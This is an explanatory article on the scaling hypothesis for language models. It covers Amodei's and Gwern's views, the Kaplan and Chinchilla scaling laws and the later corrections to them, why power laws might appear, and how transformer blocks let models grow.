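# The scaling hypothesis for large language models, from pre-training to preference data

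## What does the scaling hypothesis claim?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The scaling hypothesis is that the models gained most of their ability from growth and comparatively little from new ideas. Developers took a simple design that still works when enlarged and gave it more adjustable numbers, more text and more computation.

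### The basic terms

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion of them. The model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

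Loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. If the model gave the true next token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −log *p*, and researchers usually report the average over text that the model did not train on. With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of one quarter gives 2. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gave rough figures, in bits per character, for how predictions improve as loss falls. Random guessing gives a loss of 8. A model that has learned only how common each letter is gets to about 5, and one that can spell gets to 3 or 4. Near 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 they sound human for a few lines. People score about 0.7 on the same task. Later improvements lower the loss only slightly. For example, always picking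 the right pronoun, "he" or "she", instead of picking at random lowers it by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the difference at once.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Developers run these operations on clusters of thousands of accelerators, which are chips built to perform many calculations in parallel.

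Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Post-training comes afterwards and shapes how the model behaves. One kind of data it uses is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Either a person or another AI model may supply the label.

### From the "Big Blob of Compute" to GPT-3

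In 2017 Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" for his colleagues at OpenAI. He concluded that intelligent behaviour mostly requires "a large, minimally structured mass of computational capacity" and a training process to shape it. Most researchers at the time built a separate system for each problem, such as translation, speech or games. Amodei based his conclusion on his work at the Chinese company Baidu, where a speech recogniser improved as he added data and computation. OpenAI never published the essay, but the journalist Kevin Roose has since printed the first ten of its more than 25 pages in *The Essay That Started the AI Race*.

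Amodei compared the work to making a snowflake, which forms under the right conditions rather than being assembled from splinters of ice with tweezers. It requires the laws of physics (the training target), enough raw material (compute), a large enough chamber (parameters), the right temperature and humidity (the numerical conditions inside the network), and time (the quantity of experience). Early OpenAI employees told Roose that the document had persuaded them that scale mattered more than they had thought. Their accounts explain why OpenAI started building larger models, but they don't establish whether Amodei was right.

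Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training systems by trial, error and reward), drew a similar conclusion from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that exploit computation win in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search and learning by self-play succeeded in Go some twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton says that built-in knowledge helped at first in each case, but its benefits then levelled off.

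Sutton's lesson is about methods, and it fits language models less neatly than its popularity suggests. A Go program can generate new games by playing itself, whereas a language model in pre-training learns from what people have written. In *Position*, a critical review of common claims about these models, Rogers and Luccioni (2024) point out that the text therefore limits what computation can achieve. They add that developers routinely break Sutton's rule: when a model does badly in some area, they usually collect or create more data for that area, which amounts to putting in human knowledge by hand. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton granted that language models are a way of using massive computation, but said that they also put in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

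Gwern's essay applied the idea to language models directly, and gave it its best-known wording. The occasion was GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than OpenAI's earlier GPT model and could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had designed it to. Gwern had expected the gains from size to start fading before 100 billion parameters. They did not, and Gwern distinguished two positions:

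- **The strong scaling hypothesis.** Once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally" because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data.
- **The weak scaling hypothesis.** Researchers must still "find the right algorithms", in effect rebuilding the brain module by module. Each module will be large and expensive, and each can scale, but somebody has to invent it first.

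Gwern attributed the weak version to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the strong one to OpenAI. Gwern inferred this as an outsider from how the two laboratories behaved, and neither had formally endorsed the position. Even under the strong version, someone has to come up with a scalable design before anyone can enlarge it.

Gwern also tentatively proposed a mechanism. A large network contains many possible partial solutions. Solutions that memorise are the easiest to learn, so a small model with little data stops there. Memorising tens of thousands of sums may take no more room than storing the procedure for addition. But no table can hold all the arithmetic on the internet, and with enough data, predicting well by memorising takes more room than learning the procedure.

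In February 2026 Amodei restated his own version to Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that he still held the 2017 hypothesis, and recalled seven factors that matter while clever techniques mostly do not:

1. the amount of raw compute;
2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality and distribution of the data, which must be broad;
4. the length of training;
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as next-token prediction or the pursuit of a reward;
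6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, the measures that keep the arithmetic numerically stable in a very large network.

Amodei's list includes more than size. Two of the seven factors, the quality of the data and the choice of objective, require judgement as well as money. To illustrate the importance of broad data, Amodei says that GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of literary text and generalised poorly, and that generalisation came only when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a wide scrape of the web. GPT-2 was also a much bigger model, so the example does not isolate the effect of breadth. Because the list covers so much, it is harder to refute than Gwern's strong hypothesis. If a team filters its training text and the model improves, Amodei can count that as a success for the third factor, while a critic can count it as a new idea.

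### Three claims under one name

People who say that "scaling works" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that loss falls predictably as inputs grow. Researchers fit an equation to small training runs and use it to forecast the loss of a large one. Evidence against the claim would be a large model, trained by the same recipe, whose loss is well above the forecast, or a curve that flattens early. Gwern half expected such a result before GPT-3.

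A bolder claim is that a model's abilities improve as its loss falls. The argument is that once a model has learned the easy patterns, the cases that remain require some understanding, such as knowing what a freezer does in order to predict the next word about ice cream put in one. Gwern found this logic impeccable but unconvincing on its own, and listed ways it could fail. The necessary text might not exist, or a model might keep absorbing surface facts without ever learning anything deeper. Evidence against the claim would be models whose loss keeps falling while their results on a wide range of tasks stop improving, or models with equal loss but very unequal abilities. Individual tasks can depart from the trend. Rogers and Luccioni cite the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that found tasks on which the larger models of 2022 did not seem to do better.

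One can also claim that ability rises as loss falls without being able to predict which abilities will appear when. Gwern used the published curve to estimate that a thousand times more compute would lower GPT-3's loss from about 1.73 to about 1.24. In the essay's question-and-answer passage, Gwern answered "I don't know" when asked what such a model could do, and knew of nobody who had made a numerical prediction of the point at which GPT-3's new abilities would appear.

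The scaling hypothesis takes its name from the claim that scale explains more of the progress in language models than new ideas do. This claim could be false even if loss fell as predicted and ability improved with it, because better designs and training methods could have caused most of the progress. The claim would be weaker if researchers held compute and data at an old level, switched to newer methods, and recovered most of the gains of the intervening years.

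Part of the dispute is over whether to credit efficiency gains to scale or to ideas. Suppose a new design reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute. A believer in scale may say that the design merely made compute go further, while a sceptic may say that an idea achieved what would otherwise have taken ten times the compute. Two years after the first essay, Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* attributed the field's progress almost entirely to hardware "and making better use of hardware", which could include many ideas.

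### Direct and indirect evidence

The evidence that newspapers report most often is growth in cluster size, training time and the amount of text, which bears on the hypothesis only indirectly. A company that doubles its cluster may be acting on private test results that outsiders never see, so the purchase is some evidence. But a company can make a large bet without being certain. Amodei told Patel that when he first saw the scaling results, in 2019, he put the odds at about even. OpenAI, in Gwern's account, had little to lose because it could never have matched DeepMind by using DeepMind's methods.

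Such bets can also go wrong. In remarks reported in 2026 by The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*, Amodei said that if he bought a trillion dollars' worth of compute for the end of 2027 and revenue came to only 800 billion, nothing could save the company. Even if the models were as capable as he had forecast, the purchase could ruin the company because customers arrived a year late. Another risk is buying the wrong input. By 2022 several laboratories had raced to build models with ever more parameters. DeepMind's results with a model named Chinchilla then implied that the largest models had been trained on too little text for their size. Gwern, who still believed in the scaling hypothesis, predicted that parameter counts would stop growing for ordinary designs. Anyone who had relied on the parameter counts of 2021 would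 have been wrong about which input to increase.

Comparing famous models does not solve the problem, because too much changes between them. Rogers and Luccioni compare BERT, a 2018 Google model with 340 million parameters and about 3.3 billion tokens of training text, with PaLM, a 2022 Google model with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens. Accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another rose from 70.1% to 95.7%. But the design and training set-up had changed along with the parameters and data, and some test questions may have been in PaLM's training text, so we can't tell from the two scores which of these contributed most. Rogers and Luccioni also note that Meta's LLaMA models perform very well despite being much smaller than GPT-3. This is evidence against parameter count as the full explanation, but not against scale in Amodei's wider sense, since Meta trained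 the LLaMA models on more text than GPT-3 had.

Direct evidence comes from controlled experiments in which researchers fix the design and the data, train a series of models that differ only in size, and test each on the same held-out material. They then do the same for the quantity of data or for compute. Rogers and Luccioni, though sceptical, accept the finding that larger models with the same design and training text tend to do better, even on test questions written to trip them up. This is good evidence that size has an effect, but it does not show how much of the historical progress that effect accounts for, or whether it continues beyond the largest model in the series.

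### Why preference data is a hard test

Pre-training suits the scaling hypothesis especially well. People have already written huge quantities of text for other reasons, and the correct prediction at each point is the token that comes next. Preference data has neither advantage. Someone has to produce each pair of answers for the purpose, read both, and choose one. When people do this, it takes their time, and difficult subjects require experts. The choice is also a matter of judgement. Two careful readers may disagree about which of two condolence letters is better, with no answer key to settle it.

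A label also carries very little information, at most 1 bit for a choice between two answers. At the human score of 0.7 bits per character, a thousand-character answer carries about 700 bits when the task is to predict its text. The comparison is crude, since one well-chosen judgement may matter more than a page of text, but it shows why one cannot assume that a curve measured on tokens will hold for labels.

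The objective is different as well. Developers commonly train one model, the reward model, to score answers as the labellers would, and then train the language model to earn higher scores. Neither step is next-token prediction on a large body of text, so the pre-training curves do not apply, and each of the three claims needs to be tested again. Researchers need to find out whether the reward model's error falls predictably as the number of pairs grows, whether a more accurate reward model leads to better answers, and whether any improvement in the answers comes from the extra pairs or from a better way of using the old ones.

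Amodei's list of objectives that can scale includes the "more subjective" rewards that developers derive from human feedback, but the examples of scaling he gave Patel came mainly from mathematics contests and other tasks with rewards. He admitted to some remaining doubt about work that no test can check, such as writing a novel, where developers have to rely on somebody's preference.

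## How do pre-training scaling laws work, and how well do they hold?

Scaling laws are equations that researchers fit to small training runs to forecast the loss of larger ones. They are the main evidence that loss falls predictably as model size, data and compute grow. Researchers have used them to forecast some very large runs accurately, but the best-known laws contained errors that took years to find.

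### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

An early broad survey came from Baidu, Amodei's former employer. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task they trained models on a small fraction of the data, then on roughly twice as much, and so on, looking for the best model size at each step. The work took about 50 years of GPU time. In all four tasks the error followed a power law in the number of training examples, *m*:

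error = *a* × *m*^(−*b*)

Under a power law, error = *a* *m*⁻ᵇ, where *m* is the amount of data, so doubling the data always multiplies the error by the same factor, however much data there was to begin with. Taking logarithms gives log(error) = log *a* − *b* log *m*, a straight line with slope −*b*. The results therefore fall on a straight line when each step along both axes of a graph stands for a tenfold change, and a researcher can forecast the error of a larger run by extending that line.

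Hestness and colleagues found shallower slopes than theory predicted. Most theoretical work gave *b* as 0.5 or 1, and at 0.5, four times the data halves the error. The measured values were about 0.3 for speech and images, 0.13 for translation, and 0.066 for models that predict the next word. At 0.066, doubling the text lowers the loss by about 4.4%, and halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much text.

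Better designs moved the line down without making it steeper. Two different types of network gave almost the same slope on word prediction. For models that predict characters, switching to a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) cut the loss by about 5% at every quantity of data. By the measured slope, using about 1.7 times as much text would give the same reduction. These results suggest that a new method lowers the loss by a fixed proportion, and that further improvement comes from scaling up. But Hestness and colleagues tested only 2017-era designs, and they left open whether some other method could change the slope.

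Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for transformers, the design behind the GPT models. Most of them, including Amodei, worked at OpenAI. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They fitted a separate power law for each input, assuming the others were plentiful. The last two columns below follow from their exponents.

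| Input | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | about 9,000 times |
| Tokens | 0.095 | 6% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, divided as well as possible | 0.050 | 3% | about 1 million times |

The trend in compute held over eight orders of magnitude, and the network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, mattered little. The equations set no lower limit on the loss, so taken literally they imply that enough compute would bring it to almost zero. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curves must flatten before then, but saw no sign of flattening in their largest models.

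### The Chinchilla equation

Two years later DeepMind added the lower limit and put both inputs into one formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this equation:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

- *L* is the loss per token, using natural logarithms. The unit is the nat, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.
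- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would suffer because text is partly unpredictable. No model can be sure which name a novelist will give the next character.
- *A*/*N*^α is the penalty for having a model of limited size. The constants *A* and α set how large it is and how fast it shrinks.
- *B*/*D*^β is the penalty for having trained on a limited amount of text, with *B* and β playing the same roles.

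The published values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* floating-point operations (FLOP). To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2*N* operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4*N*, which brings the total to 6*N* per token. For GPT-3, which trained on 300 billion tokens, the 6*ND* rule gives its total of roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the rule with a detailed count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than about 10%.

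They then put the approach to a test. DeepMind already had a model named Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The new analysis implied that a model a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much text, would do better for about the same compute. DeepMind built Chinchilla to those proportions. With the published constants, the equation gives:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
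|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6*ND*) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Making the model smaller raises the loss by about 0.03, and the extra text lowers it by about 0.09. Gopher had so many parameters that its limited size added little to the loss, and nearly all the avoidable loss came from training on too little text.

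Chinchilla achieved a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of test texts. On its web pages, for instance, Chinchilla's loss was 0.667 bits per byte and Gopher's was 0.691. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla was trained on far more text, which made it more likely that some test passages were in its training data, and because DeepMind had also changed the optimiser. Hoffmann and colleagues also had only these two runs at that scale. Still, their advice held up at nearly 200 times the largest compute budget in one of their main experiments, which was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

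### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

With a fixed compute budget *C*, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Substituting *D* = *C*/(6*N*) into the equation and minimizing the loss gives a best model size that grows as *C* to the power β/(α+β). If α and β are about equal, this power is about one half, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the power of compute with which the best model size grows in three ways. Taking the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute gave 0.50. Training models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and finding the best size for each gave 0.49. Fitting the equation gave 0.46. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73. Under Kaplan's estimate, the best use of ten times the compute is a model about 5.5 times larger trained on 1.8 times the text. Under Hoffmann's, both should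 grow about 3.2 times. Several laboratories had followed the earlier advice, which is why GPT-3 and Gopher were both trained on 300 billion tokens despite their different sizes.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments to the parameters are at each stage of training. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting one thing at a time, over more than 900 runs. On one of their two datasets the power changed as follows:

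| Set-up | Power of compute for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and other settings for each model size, with no decay in the learning rate | 0.50 |

The final layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this layer out of their compute count, which made little difference for large models but understated the compute used by the smallest ones by about 90%. During the warm-up, the opening stretch of training, the adjustments to the model start small and grow. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than some of the small models should have trained in total. The schedule that Hoffmann's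 team had blamed turned out to matter little.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. Kaplan's team had also excluded the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, from their parameter counts. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla equation to calculate the power someone would find if they left out those parameters and studied only models as small as Kaplan's, and got 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, and got 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The two papers give different weight to optimiser settings, but both trace much of the error to the layers that handle the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model and very little of a large one.

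This error was not visible in Kaplan's graph. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the mistaken line, it accounted for 99.9% of the variation in their points, slightly more than the corrected line did. A systematic error that shrinks as models grow can change a line's slope while leaving it almost perfectly straight, so a close fit among small models is weak evidence that the slope is right.

### Correcting the Chinchilla constants

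The Chinchilla paper also contained a mistake. Its first two methods implied about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, while its third, a fitted equation, implied about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have the original data, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they reconstructed 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the paper's graphs and fitted the same equation again.

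| Constant | Published | Refitted (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| *A* | 406 | 482 (125) |
| *B* | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 (0.02) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 (0.02) |

The refitted equation implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fit was off because their program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the errors look so small that the program stopped before reaching the best answer. The same fault explained their narrow confidence interval for the exponent on compute, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. The published text also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which added further error.

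The correction supports the practical advice but weakens confidence in the individual constants. With the refitted values, the predicted losses for Gopher and Chinchilla become 2.00 and 1.97. Both are close to the original predictions, and Chinchilla's loss is still lower, but by less than half the original margin. Two sets of constants can therefore give nearly the same loss for a large model but different estimates of the reduction possible with more text.

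### Forecasts of large runs

Predicting a model's loss before its training run finishes is a harder test of a scaling law than fitting past results, because researchers can't adjust the equation to match the outcome. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method as GPT-4, using at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a power law plus a constant for the irreducible loss to their results. Shortly after GPT-4's run began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate, and its graph shows GPT-4 on the fitted curve.

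The forecast is impressive because it reached so far beyond the data, but outsiders can't check it. OpenAI gave no numerical error and withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data. It also didn't say whether it had made similar forecasts for other models, so we don't know how often they fail. OpenAI developed training methods that behave the same way at every scale to make the forecast work. Its success therefore shows that a laboratory can make loss predictable, but not that loss is predictable however a model is trained.

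Marin, which develops models in the open, has published a more detailed test. According to the model card for *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, part of Marin's Delphi series, the team registered a forecast in advance for its largest run, which had 25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens and about 10²³ FLOP. The forecast came within 0.2% of the actual loss and needed 300 times less compute than the run. If the loss was near 2, as for Chinchilla, the error was about 0.004, well below the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. The percentage makes the forecast look slightly better than it was, since most of a loss near 2 is irreducible. As a share of the loss that training can still reduce, the error would be nearer 2 or 3%. The run also used only about a third of GPT-3's compute, so it is better evidence for the method than for how the largest models behave. Marin has released the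 trained models, so other researchers can check the fit.

### Limits of the fits

Each set of constants is specific to the text, tokeniser and training recipe that produced it. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* says that fitting a scaling law usually requires a single family of models with the same architecture and training distribution. Some results do carry over to other data. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their analysis on web pages and on computer code, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50 and 0.53 respectively. But others have found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality text. The equation also assumes that the model is trained on each piece of text about once, so it doesn't cover repeated data.

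Even on one kind of text, a scaling law's predictions depend on which training runs it is fitted to. If every model in a study has 20 tokens per parameter, size and text always rise together, and researchers can't separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that Chinchilla's equation, when fitted to such runs, accounted for 78% of the variation in loss on average among models with other ratios, and Kaplan's for 50%. This matters in practice because developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, to get a good model that is cheap to run.

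Researchers also have not settled on the right equation. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of Kaplan's and Chinchilla's equations. On one large set of runs, the combined form cut the error in predicting larger models by about two-thirds, but it was only slightly better than Chinchilla's on the most distant predictions. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* proposes a chain of smoothly joined power laws, because a single power law cannot follow the bends that researchers see in the curves for tasks such as arithmetic. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 scaling-law papers, found that choices about the equation, the training set-up and the fitting procedure can change a study's conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the work.

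The irreducible loss is especially uncertain, and it matters most for long-range forecasts. Nobody has trained a language model close enough to this limit to measure it, so researchers estimate it by extrapolating the fitted curve. Chinchilla had about 0.25 of reducible loss left according to the original constants, and about 0.16 according to the refitted ones. Gwern's estimate for GPT-3 with a thousand times more compute matches the result of a power law with no lower limit, and a lower limit would make the true gain smaller.

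Each further reduction in loss also takes more compute. With the refitted constants and the best division of compute, the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it. Halving it takes about 50 times the compute. Halving it again takes another 50-fold increase, to roughly 2,400 times the original amount, and brings half as much improvement as the first halving. A scaling law can therefore hold perfectly even as further growth becomes unaffordable. It also doesn't predict how much a given fall in loss improves a model's abilities.

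### Why do power laws appear?

Theorists have several explanations for the straight lines, and the main test of each is whether it can predict the slope before anyone trains a model.

One explanation is geometric. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) cites earlier work that derives a scaling law from the dimension of the "data manifold", the surface on which the data lie within a much larger space of possibilities. Suppose a model handles a new case by comparing it with nearby examples. Halving the distance between neighbours takes twice as many examples on a line, but 2^*d* times as many on a surface of *d* dimensions. Error then falls as a power of the number of examples, with a smaller exponent when *d* is larger. A large *d* would explain the low exponents that Hestness and colleagues found, though *d* is hard to measure for language.

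Another explanation starts from word frequencies. In most languages, a few words are very common and most are rare, with a word's frequency falling roughly as a power of its rank (Zipf's law). If larger models have room for more of the rare words, what they still miss also shrinks as a power law. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, worked this out exactly for a toy model that predicts each word from the previous one alone. The predicted curves closely matched experiments on two collections of real text. Real language models use far more than the previous word, so the match supports this mechanism but doesn't show that it is the main one in large transformers.

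Power laws can also appear without any such pattern in the data, so Zipf's law can't be their only source. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers to predict random walks, in which a point hops at random along the links of a network. The loss still followed scaling laws when the correlations in the data had no power-law structure. They also trained models on text from a series of increasingly simple language models. The exponents changed steadily as the text became simpler, so the structure of the data seems to affect them.

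*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a successful prediction. The researchers measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls with more context. Roughly, more training text lets a model pick up fainter correlations over longer distances, and the longer context makes the next token easier to predict. From these two measurements, without fitting anything to the results, they calculated how fast loss should fall as training text increases. Their calculations closely matched experiments with GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models. But the experiments used only two datasets, TinyStories (simple children's stories) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles), and the formula covers growth in text, not in parameters. Cagnetta and colleagues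 say that no earlier theory could predict the exponents of any modern language model trained on natural text. For the mixed web-scale data of commercial models, developers still measure the exponent by training small models.

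## Why can one transformer block be repeated at almost any size?

The scaling laws above describe transformers, which consist mainly of a stack of transformer blocks. Every block has the same design but its own parameters. Developers can build a bigger model by widening the blocks, adding more of them, or both. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design in a translation system with two stacks of six blocks. GPT-3 has a single stack of 96, and the largest Llama 3 model has one of 126. Papers usually report the number of blocks as the number of layers.

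### Inside a block

The model's embeddings first turn each token into a list of numbers. The length of this list is the model's width, which is 12,288 in GPT-3. Each block then updates the list twice, first with an attention layer and then with a feed-forward layer. Each layer computes its output from the current list and adds it back in.

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The block multiplies each token's state by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value, which are also lists of numbers. It then scores how relevant one token is to another by multiplying the first token's query by the second token's key, number by number, and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the block averages the values using those weights:

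Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *d* is the length of a key. If three tokens have scores of 2, 0 and 0 after division by √*d*, the first gets about 79% of the weight and the others about 11% each. A block runs many of these calculations, called heads, side by side and combines their results with a fourth matrix. GPT-3 has 96 heads per block.

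The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. In the original design, it multiplies the token's state by a matrix that makes the state four times longer, sets any negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that restores the original length.

Two further parts make it practical to stack many blocks. Normalisation rescales the numbers in a token's state to a standard range. The residual connection adds each layer's output to the state that went in, instead of replacing it. Since a block's input and output are lists of the same length, any number of blocks can follow one another.

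### Training on every token at once

Before 2017 the leading language models were recurrent networks, which calculate their state at each token from their state at the previous one. A passage of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 steps in sequence, however many chips are available. An attention layer processes all the tokens in a fixed number of steps. The transformer's blocks still have to run one after another, but GPT-3 uses 96 of them whether the passage has ten tokens or 2,000.

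Processing the whole passage together would let the model cheat by reading the token it is supposed to predict. A mask prevents this by setting the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. A single pass then yields a separate prediction at every position. Held, in *Training Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides from Georgia Tech, gives the example of "Hello World!", for which the loss is

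−[log P("World" | "Hello") + log P("!" | "Hello World") + log P(end of text | "Hello World!")]

GPT-3 handles up to 2,048 tokens at a time, so each full-length passage gives it about 2,000 predictions to learn from in one pass. But it generates text one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it.

In the first tests, the larger of Vaswani and colleagues' two translation models scored 28.4 on a standard measure of English-to-German translation. The best earlier system, which combined several networks, had scored 26.4 and used over three times as much compute. A drawback of attention is that it scores every token against every other, so doubling the length of a passage quadruples the number of scores.

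### Size from two numbers

Kaplan and colleagues showed that a transformer's parameter count follows almost entirely from its number of layers and its width. Attention uses four matrices, each with width × width entries. The feed-forward layer uses two matrices, each four times that size. One block therefore has 4 + 8 = 12 times width² parameters, and the whole stack has about

*N* = 12 × layers × width²

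Doubling the number of layers doubles the size of the model, and doubling the width quadruples it. The dimensions below come from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

| Model | Layers | Width | Formula | Stated size | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Small | 12 | 768 | 0.08 billion | 0.125 billion | 0.0006 |
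| GPT-3 6.7B | 32 | 4,096 | 6.4 billion | 6.7 billion | 0.00012 |
| GPT-3 | 96 | 12,288 | 173.9 billion | 175 billion | 0.00006 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 6.4 billion | 8 billion | 0.0003 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 64.4 billion | 70 billion | 0.00015 |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 405.9 billion | 405 billion | 0.00008 |

The formula leaves out the embeddings, which make up about a third of the smallest model and well under 1% of GPT-3.

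The close match for Llama 3 405B is partly coincidence. Its feed-forward layers have three matrices instead of two, each with 3.25 times width² parameters, and its 128 attention heads share only eight sets of keys and values, which saves memory when the model generates text. Each block therefore has 11.875 times width² parameters, or about 401.7 billion across all blocks. The input and output vocabulary tables add about 4.2 billion, which brings the total back to nearly 406 billion.

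### Keeping a tall stack trainable

Researchers had to solve several numerical problems before they could stack so many blocks. Training works out how to adjust each parameter by passing a signal backwards from the loss, through the last block to the first. In a plain stack, each block multiplies this signal by some factor. If that factor were 0.9, about one part in 25,000 of the signal would remain after 96 blocks. The residual connection avoids this by making a layer's output *x* + *f*(*x*). Its rate of change is then 1 + *f*′(*x*), and the 1 lets part of the signal through at full strength.

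The position of the normalisation step also matters. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each addition, so every layer rescaled the running state itself. GPT-2 and GPT-3 normalise only the copy of the state that goes into each layer:

| Design | Output of each layer |
|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | normalise(*x* + *f*(*x*)) |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | *x* + *f*(normalise(*x*)) |

With the later arrangement, the state has an uninterrupted path from the bottom of the stack to the top.

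The attention formula divides scores by √*d* because they spread out as keys get larger. If the numbers in a query and a key are random, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, their score has a variance of *d*. GPT-3's keys have 128 numbers, so without the division scores would typically differ by 11 or more. A gap of 11 gives one token about 60,000 times the weight of another, and the softmax function is then so flat that training can barely adjust those weights.

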